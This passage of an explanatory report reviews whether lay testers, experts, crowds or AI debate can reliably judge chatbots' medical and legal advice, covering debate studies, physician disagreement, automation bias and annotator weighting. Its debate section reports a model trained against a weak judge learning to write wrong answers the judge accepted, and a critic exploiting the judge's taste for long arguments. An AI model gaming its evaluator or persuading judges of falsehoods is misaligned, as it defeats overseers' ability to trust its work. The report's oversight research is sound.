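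The case for debate is that an opponent with equal knowledge can point out a flaw that the judge would miss. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a man on warfarin. One model defends the advice, and its opponent wins by pointing out that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The judge doesn't have to think of that risk, only look up whether it is real and serious. Debaters should also stop making false claims if they learn that opponents will expose them. This argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

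In consultancy, a single model argues for one of two answers with no opponent, and the judge can question it before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. A lay tester who reads one confident answer is in much the same position, because nobody will mention the flaw unless the tester asks the right question. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which people reward answers that merely sound true. It is harsher than ordinary chatbot use, because a chatbot is usually right more than half the time and isn't told to defend a falsehood. In a milder version called open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it selects as correct, much as the assistant did in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

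### The first encouraging results

Michael and colleagues used questions about long science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Three months after this study appeared, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported similar debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

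| Study | Debaters | Judges | Correct with debate | Correct with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and people who also saw a debate did much better. GPT-4 did worse as a debater in the earlier study, partly because it quoted little from the story and often repeated the same quotations.

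Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. In about half of all mistakes in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The judges' average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have earned by answering "50%" immediately. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of that, so confident mistakes must have cancelled out most of the benefit of being right 74% of the time.

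Khan and colleagues also had models write several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. More persuasive debaters led language-model judges to more correct verdicts, apparently because persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants led to fewer correct verdicts.

### Why a hidden text differs from missing training

A quotation can make up for a judge not having read a story, because the judge usually understands the decisive sentence on seeing it. Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story.

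A debater can expose some bad professional advice by quoting a source the judge has not read. For example, Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* for a rule that the case had abolished. An opponent could have quoted the passage in which the court overturned the earlier decision, and a lay judge would probably have understood it.

The knee patient at the 2024 healthcare workshop presents a different problem. The clinicians who suspected sciatica read the same description of the patient that anyone could read, but they knew what pain shooting down the leg might mean. A model that favoured surgery could reply that severe knee pain is common at 79 and usually comes from the joint. The lay judge would then have two plausible arguments and would still need medical training to weigh them.

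Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap with language models as judges. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. When the debaters held a text that the judge lacked, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than without help, though judges did best when they could read the text themselves. When the debaters were merely more capable, debate brought little or no improvement over judging without help.

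The same study found a clearer advantage for debate when a model could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. For a red-teamer, this means missing fewer wrong answers and flagging more correct ones.

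### Judges who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. The study covers 507 judgements in five conditions. They picked ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words.

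In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then concluded they were not viable. One debater pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have to guess which debater was making things up.

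Before the debate, participants chose between two general statements about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. They then chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence. Carro and colleagues sorted people by their general belief and, where one group was too large, removed some of its members at random. This left 45 of the 92 debate judges and 32 of the 80 consultancy judges starting with a false general belief. The table below shows how many people switched, calculated from the published percentages.

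| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. Consultancy moved people towards the truth about as often as away from it, as expected when the consultant's side is chosen at random, yet it raised their confidence more than debate did.

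After the debate, 39 of the 92 judges still had the wrong answer. Accuracy was 57.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Judges started below 50% because so many held a false general belief. Accuracy in that group rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. Among the other judges, it rose from 62% to 70%.

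Red-teamers can start with false beliefs too. Someone who thinks that feeling well the morning after a paracetamol overdose means the danger has passed would start a debate favouring the wrong answer. Based on these figures, the debate probably would not change that person's mind.

Combining people's judgements by vote increased the benefit of debate. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted their existing answers into 72 groups of three, and determined each group's verdict by vote, without discussion. Under majority voting, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's stated confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual members improved by only about 13 points. But where most members of a group had started with a false general belief, the weighted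 vote was right only 44% of the time. In a separate condition, groups that discussed the debate afterwards gained nothing from the discussion.

The topics make this a better model of red teaming than the science-fiction stories, because the judges lacked background knowledge, not just access to a document. However, the researchers wrote the statements, and no specialist checked them. Participants also could not look anything up, whereas a tester with a search engine could have answered the Concorde question in seconds.

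### When does a weaker AI judge benefit?

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges and got mixed results. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% when it wasn't prompted towards a particular belief, while under the same condition the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the models already had the facts, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than the people's.

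The May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes more precisely when debate works. Its judges were also language models, but their task was closer to a red-teamer's. One model answered a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the problem and the whole answer.

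Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The judge improved mainly by rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairings that showed a gain, the miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points while the false-alarm rate barely changed.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. In one of those, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. People may also work through problems less when a second opinion makes checking seem unnecessary.

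Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds made no measurable difference, so a developer might get most of the value of a debate from a single independent critique. With only five pairings, the two conditions are a well-supported hypothesis rather than an established rule. Judges can also check answers about programs and puzzles step by step, which lay readers often can't do with medical advice.

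### How a bad argument could still win

One objection to debate is that a falsehood may be more persuasive than the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative argument moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Defenders of debate can reply that both sides may use rhetoric, and that in Khan and colleagues' study, more persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth. That reply is strongest where debaters can prove their claims with quotations, because otherwise the judge may have little except rhetoric to go on.

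Some arguments contain a flaw that neither side can locate, a problem that researchers call obfuscated arguments. For example, the opponent of a 30-step plan for making a molecule may know that the final result is implausible but not which step fails. Saying "there must be a mistake somewhere" will sound weak beside 30 orderly steps, even when it is true. Theorists have proposed a format called prover-estimator debate to reduce this risk. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would at least remain uncertain in such cases instead of becoming confidently wrong. But their own judges were overconfident when they felt most sure, so this is a weak safeguard.

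Judges also make systematic errors, and a debater that trains against the same judge for long enough can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic and trained it too, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked about two points higher.

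But in early trials the critic exploited the judge's preference for long arguments, writing longer and longer ones until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit also prevented the critic from explaining complicated points properly, and it worked because the researchers knew which bias to look for. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a varied jury could make judges' errors harder to exploit, since its members would be less likely to share a weakness.

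### What debate could add to a red-team exercise

After a crowd collects a chatbot's replies, a developer could have two models debate them. A critic would argue that a reply is dangerous, a defender would argue that it is not, and the tester would decide. The critic could point out an omitted warning and direct the tester to a source. This would work only if the critic could identify the danger. If both debaters were copies of the model under test, neither would raise a drug interaction that the model could not identify.

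False alarms could also be a serious problem. The human judges in these experiments chose between two answers, one of which was always wrong, but most replies in a red-team exercise may be sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are dangerous and that testers judge both kinds correctly 84% of the time, the accuracy of Michael and colleagues' judges. They would flag 42 dangerous replies and 152 sound ones. A critic told to attack every reply would probably increase the false alarms, so it should be allowed to rate a reply as sound, as in the May 2026 study.

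Debate is better suited to detecting bad advice than to detecting answers that would help an attacker. To argue that instructions for a weapon would fail, a debater might have to identify the faulty step, which could correct the instructions. A company could not safely show such a debate to a crowd of lay judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest of these experiments to medicine. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. The judges marked single claims true or false, such as the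 claim that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. A personal question about symptoms would have been a different test.

In law, *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) found that adding an AI judge to debates between models improved accuracy on contract questions. This is weak evidence of how a tenant or an employee would judge the same arguments. The nearest evidence in chemistry comes from Carro and colleagues, who included mirror-image molecules as a topic. That topic tests general scientific knowledge, not the ability to recognise an unsafe procedure.

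None of these studies asked laypeople to judge whether the medical, legal or chemical advice in a chatbot's full replies was dangerous. The sandwiching experiment proposed earlier could test this by adding two groups of laypeople. One would read a critic's objection to each reply, and the other would read the objection and a defender's response. If both groups caught the same number of dangerous replies and raised the same number of false alarms, the developer could save the cost of the defender model.

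## How reliable are the experts themselves?

Most of the evidence on how well lay people judge answers depends on experts' grades. Doctors graded GPT-3's answers before Shekar and colleagues showed them to the public, and people with legal training graded the answers from the research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. If those experts were wrong, a reader who disagreed with them may have been right. Experts can disagree with one another, accept a model's mistake because it is confidently worded, or grade an answer just outside their field. Models also now outscore many professionals on some tasks.

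### How often do doctors disagree about the same reply?

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing chatbots. Physicians judged whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion, on matters such as referring the user to emergency care or asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

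Physicians decided that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians' kappa was just under 0.4, which means they disagreed slightly more than 60% as often as they would have by chance.

The disagreement also gives a rough idea of how often one physician is wrong. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that two physicians make mistakes independently, each at a rate e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

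2e(1 − e) = 0.225

This gives an e of about 0.13, or one wrong verdict in eight. The true rate would be higher if both physicians sometimes make the same mistake, because shared mistakes cause no disagreement. Some criteria may have no single right answer, in which case the calculation overstates the errors.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient graders reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself and 13.2% where there was none. But this distinction explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which the data can't show because no physician graded the same case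 twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier verdicts only 53% of the time.

For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test of Chinese medical models, two groups of physicians each graded 5,750 replies. The difficult ones were often plausible replies that did not explicitly state when to seek emergency care or what the limits on a medicine were. Experts can therefore disagree about the same omissions that lay readers struggle to notice. One doctor may think a warning is obvious from context, while another wants it written out.

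### What is one psychiatrist's rating worth?

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm. They used written descriptions of each score and had practised together for 90 minutes.

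Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variation due to real differences between replies / total variation in the ratings

The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies rather than from the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the eight scales. For all the ratings together it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings came from the replies.

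Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable, at a predictable rate:

ICC for the average of k raters = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists gives an estimated reliability of 0.525. A developer would need about eight psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues count as excellent. For severity of harm, where the ICC for a single rater was 0.186, it would need about 13.

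The ICC can be low even when raters are careful and broadly agree, because it also falls when the replies are much alike and there are few real differences to detect. This may have happened on the two harm scales, where one psychiatrist's scores averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on each.

On other scales, the psychiatrists clearly held different standards. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for ethical boundaries and disclaimers. Of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4 on that scale, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they first ask, "could this hurt someone?" Another worried that a safe but cold reply would drive the person away, and the third wanted replies to suit the user's culture. An average of their scores may represent a view that none of them holds.

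The ratings differed least for replies about ADHD and most for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where the stakes are highest. A developer that looks only at average scores could therefore overlook one psychiatrist's serious objection to a reply on those topics.

### What happens when a doctor sees wrong AI advice?

Medical researchers often call overreliance on AI "automation bias". Red-teamers are exposed to it because the replies they test are a machine's advice.

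*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. A randomly chosen half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
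|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, correct first choices fell by about 29 percentage points on those cases, twice the average difference across all cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

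Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review article, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
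| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

References can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When physicians in these cases thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

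The study suggests that a specialist is most at risk from an answer that cites real literature for the wrong conclusion, as some legal research tools did with court judgments. It doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because the physicians themselves judged whether the sources were convincing, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder.

Doctors and AI models can make the same mistake independently, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong AI isn't always deferring to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested 13 family physicians with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically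 significant. The AI assistant improved diagnostic accuracy overall. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

Pathologists did much better in a trial of an AI system for lung samples, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and under the study's strict definition it led pathologists into harmful errors in only 12 of those. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, whereas a doctor who reads a chatbot's reply often has only the text.

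A developer can reduce the risk by asking experts to write down what a safe answer must contain before they read the model's answer. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also gave their own answer first, but some still abandoned a correct one. The developer should therefore keep a record of the first answer and review any case where the expert changes it.

### An exam with a faulty answer key

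*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for AI models, written by subject experts around the world. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using expert review and AI-assisted literature searches. It estimated that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points, conflicted with published research. Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, then did its own checks and put the figure at 18%.

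Even the lower figure is high for an answer key that experts wrote and reviewed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. That is rarely enough time to verify a specialised claim, especially for a scientist from a neighbouring field.

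The organisers probably made matters worse by choosing questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them. Models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound questions and are marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. If the organisers keep only the questions that models "failed", they will have 95 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 34%.

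A red-team exercise can concentrate experts' mistakes in the same way. If a developer studies only the replies where a strong model and a specialist disagree, the specialist will be wrong much more often than usual in those cases.

### When the model outscores the professional

In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialised legal tools. A law firm's lawyers answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers scored 69%. For accuracy alone, Scott reports 80% for the AI products and 71% for the lawyers in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*.

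The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question and received fewer scores of zero than the AI products. They also wrote shorter answers, and a correct answer could lose marks for omitting points in the reference answer. All the lawyers came from one firm, and at least one of the AI companies was a customer of Vals AI. The result shows that AI can beat practising lawyers at written research questions, but not that it gives better advice to a client whose problem is still unclear.

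Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, compared seven chatbots from late 2023 with surgeons, surgical fellows and general practitioners at a weight-loss surgery centre in Iran. All answered 40 common patient questions about an operation that removes part of the stomach. Surgeons marked 111 of the clinicians' answers (17%) incorrect, compared with 32 of the chatbots' 560 answers (6%). They marked none of the answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4 incorrect.

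The clinicians answered aloud in an exam setting. The markers counted "I don't know" as potentially harmful, so doctors were marked down for honesty that might protect a patient. The fully trained surgeons also did not differ significantly from the best chatbots.

Izadi and colleagues criticised an answer from Google's Bard that said patients could resume running and heavy lifting in the fourth week after surgery. The hospital's own rule is at least eight weeks, but the paper reports that protocols elsewhere range from seven days to more than six months, so the answer key itself could be very uncertain.

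These studies compare how well people and models answer questions, whereas a red-teamer has to judge an answer. A surgeon who forgets a vitamin deficiency in an oral exam may still notice when a chatbot's reply omits it. But a professional working with a model does not reliably outperform the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI still did not clearly outperform AI alone.

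The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did slightly worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone.

### Why expert review stops being an upper bound

Cotra's sandwiching design uses the experts' verdict as the standard because the experts know more than the model. If the model knows more than the experts, some of its correct answers will look wrong to them, and they won't be able to detect some of its mistakes.

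An expert's errors also matter more as models improve. Suppose an expert detects 80% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 replies from each of two hypothetical models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | 200 | 20 |
| Dangerous replies flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Sound replies flagged | 40 | 49 |
| All flags | 200 | 65 |

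The expert flags the right number of replies from the older model, but only by coincidence. For the newer model, the expert flags more than three times as many replies as are actually dangerous, and about three-quarters of those flags are wrong.

If a developer used these verdicts as an answer key, even a perfect judge would appear to do badly. Such a judge would flag only the newer model's 20 dangerous replies. The expert flagged 65 replies, including only 16 of those 20, so the judge's detection rate would appear to be 25% (16 of 65).

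### Does judgement improve steadily with experience?

The evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study of answers about medicines, had one, four and 23 years of professional experience. They judged answers from the chatbot and from physicians at a German hospital's drug information centre.

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged as wrong | Physicians' answers flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
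| Beginner (1 year) | 46% | 6% |
| Advanced (4 years) | 33% | 7% |
| Expert (23 years) | 56% | 17% |

The expert flagged the most answers from both sources, but the advanced evaluator flagged fewer chatbot answers than the beginner. The evaluators' field of training may matter as much as their years of work. The expert specialized in clinical pharmacology and the beginner was training in toxicology and internal medicine, while the advanced evaluator was training only in internal medicine.

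Another possible explanation is how strict each evaluator was, which the study could not rule out because it had no independent answer key. The evaluators agreed too little about which answers contained errors for their judgments to be reliable by the study's own standard. They also recognised nearly all the chatbot's answers as AI-written, so they may have looked harder for faults in those.

The weight-loss surgery study provides similar evidence. The fully trained surgeons scored higher than the surgical fellows. The general practitioners also scored higher than the fellows, though by a small and statistically insignificant margin. Izadi and colleagues suggest that the general practitioners did well because they answer patients' questions every day. For a red-team exercise, a pharmacist who handles questions about drug interactions may be more useful than a distinguished surgeon.

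### How to get better verdicts from imperfect experts

Experts can be worth hiring even if they make mistakes. The experts in Agarwal and colleagues' study needed only a health-related degree, yet they outscored laypeople on every set of medical questions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, also found evidence that experts are less likely than others to follow incorrect AI advice.

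A panel can correct many individual errors. If three physicians are each independently wrong 13% of the time, the rate implied by the HealthBench disagreements, their majority vote is wrong about 5% of the time. A vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel shares, and it can hide one member's serious objection. The developer should therefore report split votes on dangerous replies.

Reference material makes evaluators less dependent on memory. Vals AI gave its evaluators reference answers with sources, assigned at least two people to each response, and sent every score of zero to a third person. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an evaluation of an AI assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. Experienced local physicians trained together before reviewing cases, and the researchers checked how well the physicians agreed.

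Specific written criteria can help too. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced general principles for grading health answers with many yes-or-no questions, and an automated grader's agreement with a panel of six experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787.

But experts can disagree even when a question looks precise. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed chatbots' replies to a user whose delusions were growing worse. Their agreement (ICC) was 0.82 on a staged scale of how far the chatbot had recognised the problem, but only 0.28 on how well it explained the condition. They agreed even less on a simple flag for whether it had referred the user for help. Before the main exercise, a developer should have several experts grade the same small set of replies and rewrite any criteria that produce disagreement.

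## Can more testers or an automated judge replace expertise?

Specialists are expensive, and their disagreements show that they make mistakes too. A developer might therefore replace each specialist with a group of lay testers, or with a language model that can grade far more answers than the specialist could read.

### When does a vote beat a single judge?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a jury's vote is more reliable than one juror's. His theorem assumes an odd number of judges, n, who choose between two verdicts without influencing one another. Each is right with the same probability, p. The majority is then right with probability:

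P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. Adding judges raises the majority's chance of being right towards 100% if p is above one half, and lowers it if p is below one half. With p = 0.6, a majority of nine judges is right 73% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. With p = 0.4, the figures are 27% and 2%.

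A tester can be right more than half the time on sound answers but less than half the time on dangerous ones. Suppose each lay tester detects a given dangerous answer with probability 0.4 and wrongly flags a sound one with probability 0.2, and that 1% of answers are dangerous. One tester grades about 80% of all answers correctly, and a majority vote of nine raises that to 97%. But the vote also lowers the detection rate from 40% to 27%, which a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss.

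The developer can act on an answer even if only a minority of testers flag it. The table shows the results of different rules for nine testers reviewing 1,000 answers, ten of them dangerous.

| Flag the answer if at least | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 objects | 99% | 87% | 867 | 1 in 88 |
| 2 of 9 object | 93% | 56% | 567 | 1 in 61 |
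| 3 of 9 object | 77% | 26% | 267 | 1 in 35 |
| 4 of 9 object | 52% | 9% | 90 | 1 in 17 |
| 5 of 9 object | 27% | 2% | 22 | 1 in 8 |

Flagging every answer that any tester objects to catches nearly all the dangerous ones, but a specialist would then have to read 867 of the 1,000 answers. Requiring three objections looks more useful, because it catches nearly twice as many dangerous answers as a single tester does and leaves the specialist about a quarter of the answers to read.

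These testers are worth pooling because they object to dangerous answers twice as often as to sound ones. If 100 independent testers read each answer and 30 objections were enough to flag it, the pool would catch about 98% of dangerous answers and wrongly flag about 1% of sound ones. Pooling can therefore work in theory even if each tester's detection rate is low. In practice, 100 readings may cost more than one reading by a specialist, and the developer still needs some expert-graded answers to choose the threshold.

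### A fault that nobody in the crowd can see

Independence is a much harder condition to meet. Lay testers went to similar schools, read similar health advice and lack the same training, so they tend to miss the same things. Few would know that a heart attack may take hours to show on an ECG, and recruiting more lay testers does not change that.

Suppose that no lay reader can see a third of the faults, and that each reader has a 0.6 probability of seeing any of the others. The average detection rate is still 40% (two-thirds of 0.6), but a majority of nine now detects 49% of the dangerous answers, compared with 27% if each reader had a 40% chance of seeing every fault. The majority does better because each member is more likely than not to see a visible fault. If one objection is enough to flag an answer, nine testers detect almost exactly two-thirds of the dangerous answers, and adding more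 testers cannot raise the rate above two-thirds. Testers may still flag some of the remaining answers by accident, for instance by objecting to a harmless sentence, but they also flag some sound answers that way.

An average detection rate therefore can't predict what a crowd will catch. A developer could look for blind spots by having 20 testers read each of 100 answers that specialists have graded as dangerous. If every tester had a 40% chance of objecting to each answer, most answers would get around eight objections. If a cluster of these answers got no more objections than sound answers do, that would suggest a fault that the whole crowd misses.

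Shared false beliefs can do the same damage as shared ignorance. Carro and colleagues' debate experiment showed this when most of a voting group started with a false belief.

### Giving reliable testers more weight

If one tester in a crowd happens to be a pharmacist, a simple vote lets eight other people overrule them. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe a way to find the reliable people without an answer key. They train a language model on labels from many annotators and estimate each annotator's reliability at the same time, using this formula:

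P(annotator's label) = r × P(model predicts that label) + (1 − r) / K

K is the number of possible labels, and r is the annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1. In the formula, an annotator with r = 1 labels exactly as the model predicts, and one with r = 0 guesses at random. During training, annotators whose labels fit a pattern the model can learn get a higher r and more influence over what it learns next.

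The method requires a record of who gave each label, and it helps only if annotators differ in quality. Unlike voting, it works even when each item has a single label. Ghiasvand and colleagues compared it with three alternatives: training on every label equally, taking a majority vote before training, and a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates each annotator's typical errors. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models when several annotators labelled each item.

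| Task | Every label | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks, real crowd | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments, real crowd | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Emotions, trained raters of similar quality | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Commonsense questions, one reliable annotator in three (simulated) | 44.9% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |

On toxic comments, voting was worse than not combining the labels. The researchers had built each real pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the answer key, so reliability varied more than it would in an ordinary crowd. In the simulation, one annotator gave the right label 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. The older method treated the unreliable pair's consensus as correct, and its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

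Red-teamers usually choose between two verdicts, flag or approve, and REALM's reliability estimates are weakest on two-option questions. On one set of such questions, it estimated a reliability of only 0.28 for an annotator who was right 90% of the time. It still ranked the annotators correctly, so a developer could use the ranking to choose testers but should not treat the reliability estimate as a detection rate.

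Under this formula, REALM can only give a high score to an annotator whose labels the model can learn to predict. If the model and most of the crowd both rate a dangerous answer as safe, REALM may score the pharmacist who objects as if they were guessing at random. The basic method also gives each person one score for all subjects, although the pharmacist may know nothing about tenancy law. An extended version learns a separate score for each task, which would work if the developer first sorted the answers by subject.

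None of the real crowds in the study judged professional advice. For such advice, it would be safer to mix in some answers that specialists have already graded and see which testers catch the dangerous ones. Even perfectly weighting the testers' judgments can't help with a fault that no tester notices, because there is no reliable objection to weight.

### Can a language model judge medical answers?

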